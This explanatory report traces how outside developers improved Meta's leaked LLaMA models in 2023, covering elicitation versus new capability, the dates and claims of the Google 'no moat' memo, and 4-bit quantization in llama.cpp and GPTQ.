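# How fast outside developers improved LLaMA after its 2023 release, and what that predicts for research-capable open models

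## What counts as improving a released model

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta released in February 2023. Meta intended the models for researchers and forbade commercial use, but the files leaked, and within weeks outside developers had the smallest model running on hobby hardware and following instructions like a chatbot. People called all of this progress, but they used the word for several kinds of improvement, some of which cost a few hundred dollars and others millions. A claim about how fast open models improve means little unless it is clear which kind is meant.

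### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's mistakes. LLaMA-7B has about 7 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and LLaMA-65B has about 65 billion. Anyone who has the file of weights, and some fairly short code that specifies how they fit together, can run the model, copy it and continue training it, and the developer cannot take it back.

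Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, producing a base model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models pretrained on between 1.0 and 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Training LLaMA-65B took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs), or roughly 1.02 million GPU-hours, while LLaMA-7B took 82,432 GPU-hours. The team estimated that the final runs of all four sizes together used less than a third of the project's total electricity.

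A base model is awkward to use because it only continues text. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, quoted Meta's advice to write the prompt so that the answer you want is its natural continuation. A plain question might just get you more questions. Post-training, which means all training after pretraining, addresses this problem. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset (for instance, instructions paired with good answers), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

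Post-training can be very cheap. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford made *Alpaca* by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples, which took three hours on eight A100s. That is 24 GPU-hours, about 1/3,400 of the 82,432 used to pretrain the same model on the same type of chip. The computing cost under $100, and generating the examples with text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, cost under $500.

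That ratio varies between models. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts post-training at about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, *Olmo 3* (2025) gives about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training, after which the developers ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Those 21 days used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the 1.05 million that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports for the pretraining run. The leading companies have gone further in this direction. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of an existing pretrained model. So the post-training that a student group could afford in 2023 is probably not the kind that produces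 the best models now.

### Open-weight and open-source

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", but developers often blur the two. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that they tend to call a release open when they have shared only the weights.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer does not have to release the data itself, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*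 (2025). Meta's later Llama models still don't meet the definition, according to The Decoder, because Meta keeps the training data private and restricts use. Touvron and colleagues listed the original LLaMA's data sources, all of them public, but the ban on commercial use means that model doesn't meet the definition either.

Open-source models are a minority of open-weight models, and their share has been shrinking. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

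Outside developers who have only a model's weights can do any post-training they can afford. To change something about pretraining and see whether it helps, they also need the data and code, or a good substitute, and the money to run the pretraining.

### Four kinds of improvement

Cheaper access means running the same model on less powerful hardware. By mid-March 2023, people had LLaMA-7B running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, and on a phone, though Willison called the speed glacial. The main technique was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It adds no abilities and may slightly reduce accuracy, but it lets more people use the model.

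Training a new small model that catches up with an old large one is different from improving a released model. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most of the tests that Touvron and colleagues ran, and it fits on a single GPU. Like improving a released model, this makes a given level of performance cheaper, but it took a new pretraining run of 135,168 GPU-hours.

Elicitation is training that brings out abilities the base model already has. Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on instructions, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. The fine-tuning probably made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it law or chemistry. However, the team ran only one such experiment and did not test this explanation.

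Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the idea a more exact form. They look at training that rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting far from its base version. The best possible result of such training is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. This kind of training multiplies the probabilities that the base model already assigns.

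Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a problem 2% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, so the wrong answer is 25 times as likely. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of right against wrong by e, about 2.7, and the wrong answer is still about nine times as likely. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds by e⁴, about 55, and the right answer becomes roughly twice as likely as the wrong one. On a benchmark this would look like a sudden new skill, even though the model could already give the right answer before training. If the right answer's initial probability p₀ had been zero, no reward would have helped.

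A language model gives almost any string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so Li and Liu consider only what the model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation shifts probability within this support, while capability creation enlarges it. Sampling the base model many times helps tell the two apart. LLaMA-65B solved 23.7% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark on the first attempt, but for 79.3% of them at least one of 100 attempts worked. A fine-tune that raised the first-attempt score to 50% could have done so without adding anything the base model lacked. To find out, one would have to check whether the base model sometimes solved the newly solved problems.

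Specialisation means gains on one kind of task. Touvron and colleagues cite Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with further training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. At 62 billion parameters, PaLM scored 4.4% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and Minerva scored 27.6%. These scores don't show whether Minerva improved at anything besides mathematics. Even within mathematics, its lead over LLaMA-65B, which had no special training in the subject, was small on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems (52.4% against 50.9%), and large on MATH (27.6% against 10.6%).

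New general capability means improvement across unrelated tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained the model for. LLaMA-65B took about 12 times the GPU-hours of LLaMA-7B. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 35.1% for the 7B model, and 68.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 50.0%. It also did better on HumanEval and MATH. In 2023, gains this broad came mostly from new pretraining. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained its next generation on 2 trillion tokens, using 3.3 million GPU-hours between January and July of that year.

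These categories overlap because specialisation describes how wide a gain is and elicitation describes where it comes from. Minerva's gain, for example, could be partly elicitation. Li and Liu argue that post-training can also create capability if it brings in something from outside: search, tools, interaction with an environment, or answers from a stronger model. Training on another model's answers, as with Alpaca, is called distillation. Distillation spreads abilities but cannot advance the frontier by itself because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, it needs a teacher that already has them.

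Researchers have not settled how much post-training teaches models new abilities and how much it elicits abilities they already have. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) leans towards elicitation, arguing that pretraining data is so broad that a base model will rarely lack every ability relevant to a later task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. Most of the 2023 claims rested on one score before post-training and one after, and Li and Liu's main complaint is that two such scores cannot show whether the model gained an ability or already had it.

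### Three speeds

The speed people noticed in 2023 was the time from a release to its first derivative, a model made by changing the released weights. For example, Taori and colleagues published the Alpaca recipe on 13 March 2023, and by 16 March the team at Replicate, a service for running models in the cloud, had trained its own copy (Willison, 2023, *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*).

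The first derivatives took days, but ideas take longer to reach wide use. In the sample of heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues examined, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Merged models, which combine the weights of several models without further training, fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, and the sample mixes image models with language models, but the quantization figures suggest that wide adoption takes years.

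The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a score that a closed model has reached. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A company launches a closed model on 1 January that scores 70 on a test. On 1 March a lab releases the weights of a model called Heron, which scores 50. Three days later a hobbyist posts a quantized copy, and by the end of the month there are 200 derivatives, the best of which scores 55. In April someone publishes a better fine-tuning method, and by October half of all new derivatives use it, but none scores above 58. On 1 September the lab releases Heron 2, from a new pretraining run, which scores 67, and two weeks later a fine-tune of it reaches 70.

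The first derivative took three days, the method took six months to catch on, and matching the closed model took eight and a half months, nearly all of it spent waiting for Heron 2. Someone who counted derivatives in March would have seen a surge of activity but learned almost nothing about September. The time to a match depends heavily on the starting gap. If the first Heron had scored 67, the match might have come in March, and the same hobbyists would have looked far more capable.

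### If the released model can do research

A research-capable model is one that can carry out a substantial part of AI research and engineering with little human help. Anyone who downloads such a model can have copies of it repeatedly propose changes to the model, test them, and keep those that work. Which of the gains made on LLaMA in 2023 would carry over to such a model, and would they come as quickly?

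Cheaper access and simple elicitation look like the best candidates for improvement by copies of a research-capable model, because in 2023 both took skilled labour and very little computing, and the copies would supply labour. Elicitation could also matter more than it did then. If a model does good research only occasionally, making it do so reliably would be a large gain, and outsiders might manage it without a new base model. General capability would be harder to improve. Training LLaMA-65B took a million GPU-hours, and it is far from clear how much extra research labour can substitute for chips, or whether holders of the weights could shorten the lag when the next base model still has to come from a lab that can pay to train it.

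## The LLaMA leak and the "no moat" memo, February to May 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Anyone could have the code, but Meta gave the weights only to approved applicants. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industrial labs to apply, and said it would decide case by case. It wanted people without much computing power to be able to study language models, and testing a new idea takes far less computing power on a small model than on a large one.

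Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* let users copy, modify and share the models only for non-commercial research. It also banned military and surveillance uses, and its restrictions covered derivatives and text the models produced. A user who broke any term lost the licence automatically.

Outside developers already had other open-weight models, so the excitement that followed the LLaMA leak was about the quality of its weights. BLOOM, with about 175 billion parameters, had taken 1.08 million GPU-hours to pretrain, slightly more than LLaMA-65B. Touvron and colleagues considered none of the earlier open models competitive with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, or with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MMLU, against 46.9% for the smaller LLaMA-13B.

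### The leak

On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent share pieces of it with one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

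Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who described these events on GitHub as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. The files he already had included the download link Meta had sent to whoever leaked the models, and it still worked. He was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour, and then he told others about the link. Meta shut the link off within two hours. About 90 minutes after starting work on a replacement, Presser had a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads.

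At first many people thought the model was bad. Presser blamed the default settings that Meta's sample code used to pick each next token, which allowed too much randomness and didn't penalize repetition, so the model repeated itself. After changing them, he thought LLaMA was close to davinci, OpenAI's GPT-3 model. He judged this by reading its answers, largely to questions about Star Trek, so it is weak evidence about quality. But his fix resembles elicitation without training, since he didn't change the weights.

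In the same interview, on 6 March, Presser also guessed that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into something like a personal ChatGPT within a year or so, and probably within two years at most. Alpaca came out seven days later. It only partly fulfils the forecast, because the Stanford team trained it to imitate another model's answers and did not use the reinforcement learning that Presser had in mind. Still, even an experienced developer who was enthusiastic about LLaMA had expected such a model to take months.

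Meta's response was mild. It filed takedown requests after users posted copies on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, but it defended its release strategy. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted a spokesperson who acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but said the strategy still balanced responsibility with openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

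Others were more concerned. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in the worst position of all, because most of the public still lacked proper access while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model is another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) asking what risk assessment it had done, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered offering access only through a service it controlled.

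### Ten steps in five weeks

The best-known timeline of what outsiders did next comes at the end of an internal memo by an unnamed Google researcher. Several of the timeline's dates are wrong. Someone shared the memo anonymously on a Discord server, and on 4 May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.

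The table compares the memo's dates with dates supported by the projects' own pages or by people writing at the time. "Memo only" means the memo is the only source for the date. "Elicitation" most likely describes what the chatbots' training did, but none of these projects checked whether the base model could already produce the better answers occasionally.

| Date | Step | Kind of improvement | Stated cost | Memo's date |
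|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 March | llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA on ordinary processors | Cheaper access | None stated | 18 March |
| 11 March | LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi (Artem Andreenko) | Cheaper access | None stated | 12 March |
| 13 March | Alpaca (Stanford) | Elicitation, by distillation | Under $500 for data, under $100 for training | 13 March |
| By 18 March | alpaca-lora (Eric Wang) | Cheaper fine-tuning | Hours on one consumer GPU | 13 March |
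| 28 March | GPT4All (Nomic) | Elicitation, by distillation; cheaper access | About $100 for training | 25 March |
| 28 March (memo only) | Cerebras-GPT | New pretraining | None stated | 28 March |
| 28 March (memo only) | LLaMA-Adapter | Cheaper fine-tuning; specialisation in questions with images | One hour of training | 28 March |
| 30 March | Vicuna-13B (several universities) | Elicitation, by distillation | About $300 for training | 19 March |
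| 3 April | Koala (Berkeley) | Elicitation, partly by distillation | $100 for training | 3 April |
| 15 April (memo only) | Open Assistant | Elicitation, from a public dataset for reinforcement learning | None stated | 15 April |

The Google researcher's error about llama.cpp reverses the order of events. The researcher put the Raspberry Pi demonstration first, saying it "sets the stage" for efforts to shrink the model, and dated Gerganov's version, which stores each weight in 4 bits, to almost a week later. But Willison reported on 13 March that Andreenko's Raspberry Pi was running llama.cpp, with 4-bit weights, on 11 March, so Gerganov's program came first. Perhaps the researcher had a later, faster version in mind.

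The memo dates Vicuna 11 days too early. *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of its model, is dated 30 March, and the web address the Google researcher pasted into the memo contains the same date. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes the memo's main chart, which labels LLaMA and Alpaca as two weeks apart and Alpaca and Vicuna as one week apart. Both gaps were 17 days, so the chart makes progress look as if it was accelerating when it was not.

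GPT4All is harder to date. In the history of the project's introductory file, *GPT4All* (2023), one line dates from 25 March, which may be the source of the memo's date, but the description of the model was added on 28 March. Willison (2023) noted the release in *gpt4all* on 29 March. The Google researcher also described GPT4All as a collection that already included Vicuna, which can't have been true on 25 March.

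With the dates corrected, four of the steps on the memo's list came by 18 March and five more between 28 March and 3 April. The last, Open Assistant, followed almost two weeks after Koala. The memo describes "just days between major developments", which is accurate within each of the first two groups. The ten-day gap between those groups may only reflect what one person at Google happened to notice.

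On 18 March, Replicate, the cloud service that trained its own copy of Alpaca, published *Week 3 of LLaMA* (zeke, 2023), a blog post listing 15 items from that week alone. Two are blog posts. Of the other 13, nine made the models easier to run or load, such as a version in the Rust programming language, a one-line installer and a desktop application. The other four involved training, including one that taught LLaMA to talk like Homer Simpson. Much of the early work was ordinary software engineering that left the weights unchanged.

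Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford and former head of research at Hugging Face, thought somebody was almost certain to train LLaMA on instructions quickly. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," he told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023). If he is right, the ten days between the leak and Alpaca depended less on which team did it than on how many capable teams were waiting for a base model.

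### What the prices leave out

The low prices in the table made a deep impression and seem accurate for what they cover. LMSYS trained Vicuna-13B on eight A100s in one day, or 192 GPU-hours. It cut the bill from around $1,000 to $300 by renting spare capacity that a cloud company could take back at any time. Training GPT4All took about eight hours on eight A100s, or 64 GPU-hours, according to HackerNoon's *GPT4All*.

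Meta had already paid for pretraining, the expensive part. At Presser's price of about $2 an hour for an A100, the 135,168 GPU-hours used to pretrain LLaMA-13B would have cost about $270,000, or 900 times as much as turning it into Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the whole family took 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. At their assumed power use, that is about 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million at Presser's price. Meta presumably paid less per hour for its own chips, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

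Outside developers also relied on OpenAI's models for training data. The Alpaca team paid OpenAI to generate its training examples with text-davinci-003. LMSYS used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site, and the GPT4All team used about 800,000 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Koala's page places the model under both Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms for generated data. OpenAI's terms forbade using its services to develop competing models, one reason Taori and colleagues gave for keeping Alpaca non-commercial.

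The Stanford team also held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. But it published the data and the recipe, and argued that because the recipe was so simple, releasing the weights would add little further risk. Replicate trained a copy three days later, which suggests that the team was right and that withholding the weights did little to slow others once the base model and the method were public.

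### The six claims of the memo

The Google researcher concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI could win the race, because open-source developers were overtaking both. The memo uses "open source" loosely, to mean anything built on weights people could obtain. The argument rests on six claims, given here with the researcher's reasons.

1. The quality gap is closing fast. Google's models had only a slight edge, the researcher wrote, and outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. They also needed weeks where Google needed months. The support comes from the chart, which puts Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score, and from reports that people often liked Koala's or Open Assistant's answers as much as ChatGPT's. LMSYS called its own evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Other examples in the memo are about something else. A model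 running on a phone, or one that somebody personalised on a laptop in an evening, shows that access had become cheaper, and says nothing about whether the model had caught up. The comparison of $100 with $10 million also sets the price of a fine-tune against what looks like the price of a pretraining run.

2. Cheap updates stack. The researcher thought Google was neglecting LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on matrix. One person can add instruction-following, another dialogue, another tool use, and each keeps what the others did. Every add-on is restricted in form, but the sum of many need not be, so in principle a model could keep improving without anyone paying for a new pretraining run. Retraining from scratch throws all of this away. It is an attractive argument, but the projects in the table don't illustrate it very well. LMSYS, for example, took over the Alpaca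 team's training scripts and improved them, but trained Vicuna from Meta's base model. GPT4All also started from the base model, and the Koala team published its weights as a difference from base LLaMA. In these cases people were building on each other's code and ideas more than on each other's weights.

3. Fast iteration on small models beats size. An update to a model of a popular size cost about $100 and took less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea could try it and pass on the result. Given enough rounds, the researcher argued, the accumulated gains would outweigh the advantage of starting with a larger model. Measured per hour of engineers' time, the small models were already improving much faster than Google's largest ones. The inference from a fast start to a higher finish needs the gains to keep coming at something like the same rate. The memo gives no evidence on that point,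 and it could hardly have done so, since the whole record was about two months old.

4. Small, curated datasets can replace large ones. Many outside teams saved time by training on small sets of carefully chosen examples, and the researcher took this to mean that the usual relation between the amount of data and a model's quality has some give in it. Developers made these sets by filtering the best answers of an existing model or by taking examples from other projects, neither of which was common at Google. The sets were also free. All of the examples are post-training data, however. Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations went into a model that had already read a trillion tokens, so they show that a little good data is enough for teaching a base model to follow instructions. They don't show that it would be enough for making the base model.

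5. The community no longer depends on LLaMA. Here the researcher relied on Cerebras-GPT, a family of models that the company Cerebras trained from scratch. The Open Assistant project was a second reason, because it had applied its dataset to Pythia-12B, which gave people a fully open alternative to LLaMA. Cerebras-GPT beat earlier imitations of GPT-3 by a wide margin, according to the memo, but the researcher did not claim that it matched LLaMA. Elsewhere in the memo the researcher conceded that much of the work was happening on Meta's leaked weights and expected this to change as truly open models improved. And a base model from Cerebras is still a base model that some company paid to pretrain.

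6. Whoever owns the ecosystem gains most. Since outsiders were building on Meta's architecture, Meta could put their improvements straight into its own products, and had in effect acquired an enormous amount of free labour. Google had done well out of owning Chrome and Android in the same way. The researcher therefore wanted Google to publish the weights of small versions of its own language models and accept the loss of control, which was slipping away in any case because anyone with a forbidden use in mind could take a free model. This claim pulls against the previous one. If the community could easily do without LLaMA, owning LLaMA would be worth much less to Meta.

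Several of these reasons rely on a precedent from image generation. Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights, had attracted interfaces, marketplaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got. The researcher thought text now had the same conditions, a good enough open model and a cheap way to fine-tune it, but left open whether the outcome would be the same.

The researcher also argued in the memo that hobbyists could start on the leaked weights at once, because companies have to respect licences but prosecuting individuals is impractical. The researcher further claimed that LoRA add-ons were independent of Meta's licence, because people could share them without sharing Meta's weights. That claim was far from settled, since the licence restricted derivative works as well as the models themselves. Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca inherited the ban on commercial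 use, and LMSYS and the Koala team likewise accepted the LLaMA licence. But none of these teams relied on separate add-ons, and nobody seems to have tested the question in court.

### How people received it

Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, said they had verified that it was authentic and stressed that it was one employee's opinion. They said they disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked. They gave their reasons in a separate article for paying subscribers, so most people who read the memo did not see those reasons.

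Willison was much more favourable. He had been writing since March that language models were having their "Stable Diffusion moment", a phrase the Google researcher borrowed, linking to his post. On the day of publication he called the memo the most interesting thing he had read about language models in some time, and said the analysis would stand even if the document turned out to be fake. He highlighted its argument about LoRA and its conclusion that the ability to train large models from scratch was now much less of an advantage. But he was mostly summarising and did not check the timeline.

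The Decoder warned that the memo probably represented a single view within Google and that nothing suggested it would change the company's strategy. It also cited a Washington Post report that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told staff in February that they could no longer publish research as freely and should share work only once it was part of a product. The memo recommends nearly the opposite, and The Decoder thought it might be a direct answer to Dean.

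Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already raised one of the memo's premises in March, that closed companies could not keep their advantage to themselves. The day after Alpaca's release, he pointed out that a company that lets the public use its model also lets competitors copy much of its fine-tuning by training on the answers. He added that a ban on selling such copies, if it worked, would just move them to BitTorrent, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. His argument is narrower than the Google researcher's because it covers only catching up with a closed model.

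Neither Patel and Ahmad nor The Decoder reported a reply from Google, OpenAI or any other lab. The closest thing to an official Google position at the time was therefore Dean's reported restriction on publishing, which came before both the leak and the memo.

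## Running LLaMA on ordinary computers through quantization

Memory was the main obstacle to running the leaked LLaMA models on ordinary computers. LLaMA uses practically every weight to produce each token, so the computer must either keep all the weights in fast memory or take far longer per token by reading them from disk. The smallest model has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

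| Weights | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (LLaMA-7B) | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 65 billion (LLaMA-65B) | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3, 2026) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Real files differ a little from these figures. Willison gave 13.48 GB and about 4 GB for LLaMA-7B. The larger file is below 14 GB because the model has closer to 6.7 billion weights, and the smaller is above 3.5 GB because a 4-bit file also stores the information needed to convert its 4-bit numbers back into weights. A running model also needs memory for the text it has processed so far. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) puts this at about 9 GB for 2,048 tokens in a model with 175 billion parameters.

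### Rounding one block by hand

A 4-bit number can take 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Weights are mostly small fractions, so the software divides them into blocks and gives each block a scale, d. It stores an integer q for each weight and calculates the approximate weight, d × q, when the model runs.

If the largest weight in a block of eight (ignoring signs) is −0.56, the software divides it by −8 to get a scale of 0.07. It then divides every weight in the block by 0.07 and rounds each result to the nearest integer.

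| Original weight | Divided by 0.07 | Stored integer | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.71 | 2 | 0.14 |
| −0.31 | −4.43 | −4 | −0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 5.71 | 6 | 0.42 |
| −0.22 | −3.14 | −3 | −0.21 |
| 0.08 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.07 |
| −0.56 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.56 |
| 0.27 | 3.86 | 4 | 0.28 |

No weight has changed by more than 0.03. The block used to take 8 × 16 = 128 bits, and now it takes 8 × 4 = 32 bits plus 16 for the scale, or 6 bits per weight. The scale accounts for 2 of those 6 bits, so to reduce this overhead, the basic 4-bit format in llama.cpp shares one scale among 32 weights. Each block then takes 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight.

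Larger blocks are less accurate because a single large weight sets the scale for the whole block. If the −0.56 above had been −5.6, the scale would have been 0.7, and six of the other seven weights would have rounded to zero. In late April 2023, *QX_4 quantization*, by llama.cpp contributor ikawrakow, proposed a way to use small blocks with less storage for their scales. Each block of 8 weights gets a rough 8-bit scale, and 16 such blocks share one precise 16-bit scale. This takes 5.125 bits per weight instead of 6.

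### From llama.cpp to GGUF

Georgi Gerganov put llama.cpp online on 10 March 2023, a week after the leak. Its main goal, according to the README (llama.cpp, 2023), was to run the model with 4-bit weights on a MacBook. Gerganov had "hacked" it together in an evening, had tested only the 7B model and did not know whether it worked correctly. Willison, in *80 posts tagged "llama"*, reported it running on his MacBook on 11 March. It took about ten seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, and by 14 March someone had it running on a Pixel 5 phone at one token per second.

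Nouamane Tazi had adapted the program to another model, BLOOM, by 16 March, and Gerganov had added Cerebras-GPT support to its underlying library by the end of the month.

Gerganov's program rounded every weight separately, as in the table. A more careful method already existed. Frantar and colleagues, from the research institute IST Austria, ETH Zurich and the company Neural Magic, had published GPTQ in October 2022, four months before Meta announced LLaMA. They chose the integers to keep each layer's output close to the original, which matters more than keeping each weight close. In symbols, for a layer with weights W and typical inputs X, they looked for quantized weights Ŵ that minimise

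‖WX − ŴX‖²

The inputs came from running 128 pieces of ordinary web text through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights in order, and after each one it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error.

Suppose two weights are both 0.6, their inputs are almost always equal, and each weight must be rounded to a whole number. Plain rounding turns both weights into 1, so they total 2 instead of 1.2. GPTQ rounds the first to 1, which is 0.4 too high, then lowers the second by 0.4 to compensate and rounds the resulting 0.2 to 0. The total is 1, which is much closer to 1.2.

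Quantizing a 175-billion-parameter model this way took about four hours on one A100. At 3 bits, OPT-175B, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, used about 63 GB and ran on one 80 GB A100, while the 16-bit version needed five. The 3-bit version also generated text about 3.25 times as fast, because generation speed depends largely on how long it takes to read the weights from memory.

Outside programmers then adapted the method in a project called GPTQ-for-LLaMa. A conversion script in llama.cpp could read the project's files, except those in the project's newest format. So the research group supplied the best-tested algorithm, while hobbyists and independent programmers wrote the software most people used.

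In June 2023 llama.cpp's contributors added the "k-quants", a family of 2- to 6-bit formats. These formats built on ikawrakow's idea of shared scales, grouped weights into large blocks of 256, and gave more bits to the layers most affected by rounding. A later round of this tuning, *Quantization imrovements for k_quants*, made the 2-bit version of a Llama 2 model 0.5% larger and improved its score on a standard test by about 2%.

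GGUF, a file format that puts a model's weights, vocabulary and settings into one file, followed in August 2023. Users of the older conversion script had to find a separate vocabulary file and sometimes another for Alpaca. GGUF doesn't make a model smaller or more accurate by itself. Today llama.cpp's *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++* lists online tools that convert and quantize a model for anyone with a Hugging Face account. Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, has since joined Hugging Face, according to Willison, so the project no longer depends only on volunteers.

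### The loss at each bit width

The usual measure of damage is perplexity, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(next token))

When Willison wrote about Alpaca in mid-March 2023, he had not yet seen a robust comparison between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of LLaMA-7B. Developers soon measured the difference in perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Sagrista's *GGUF quantization guide* reports that quantizing a 7B model raises perplexity by 0.0004 at 8 bits, 0.08 at 5 bits and 0.25 at 4 bits, in the simplest format at each width. On a perplexity of about 6, the 4-bit increase is around 4%.

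The table shows how much quantization raised perplexity over that of the 16-bit version, for larger models and for GPTQ. The Llama 2 figures come from llama.cpp's *perplexity* (2023) and the rest from Frantar and colleagues. The last column uses plain rounding, with one scale for each whole row of weights.

| Nominal bits | Llama 2 70B, llama.cpp | OPT-6.7B, GPTQ | OPT-175B, GPTQ | OPT-175B, plain rounding |
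|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | – | – | – |
| 4 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 3 | – | 37% | 4.1% | over 800 times higher |
| 2 | 8.8% | – | 15% | – |

The 2-bit row is less comparable than it looks. Q2_K uses about 3.35 bits per weight on Llama 2 7B, according to llama.cpp's *quantize*, once the scales and the more precise layers are counted, while the GPTQ result uses about 2.2.

Quantization reduces quality only slightly down to 4 bits, but the losses then grow quickly. They are generally smaller for larger models. Someone with a fixed amount of memory therefore had to choose between a larger model and more bits per weight. In ikawrakow's measurements on LLaMA, the 7B model at 4 bits took 4.2 GB and had a perplexity of 6.14 (lower is better). The 13B model at 3 bits took 6.45 GB and did better, at 5.51. At 2 bits, however, the 13B model's perplexity was 6.74, worse than the 7B model's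 at 4 bits, even though its file was larger.

Recent models show the same pattern on tests of actual tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports results for a family of open models in several GGUF formats. The 32B model lost no points at any quantization level. The 3.7B and 0.9B models, which fit most easily on a phone, lost the most, dropping 6.9 and 5.3 points in a common 4-bit format.

Careful comparison of llama.cpp's quantization formats came late, given how many people used them. In January 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use* (2026) reported that nobody had compared the formats on one modern model with a common procedure, and then did so for an 8B model. Until then, users relied mostly on scattered test results and advice in discussion threads.

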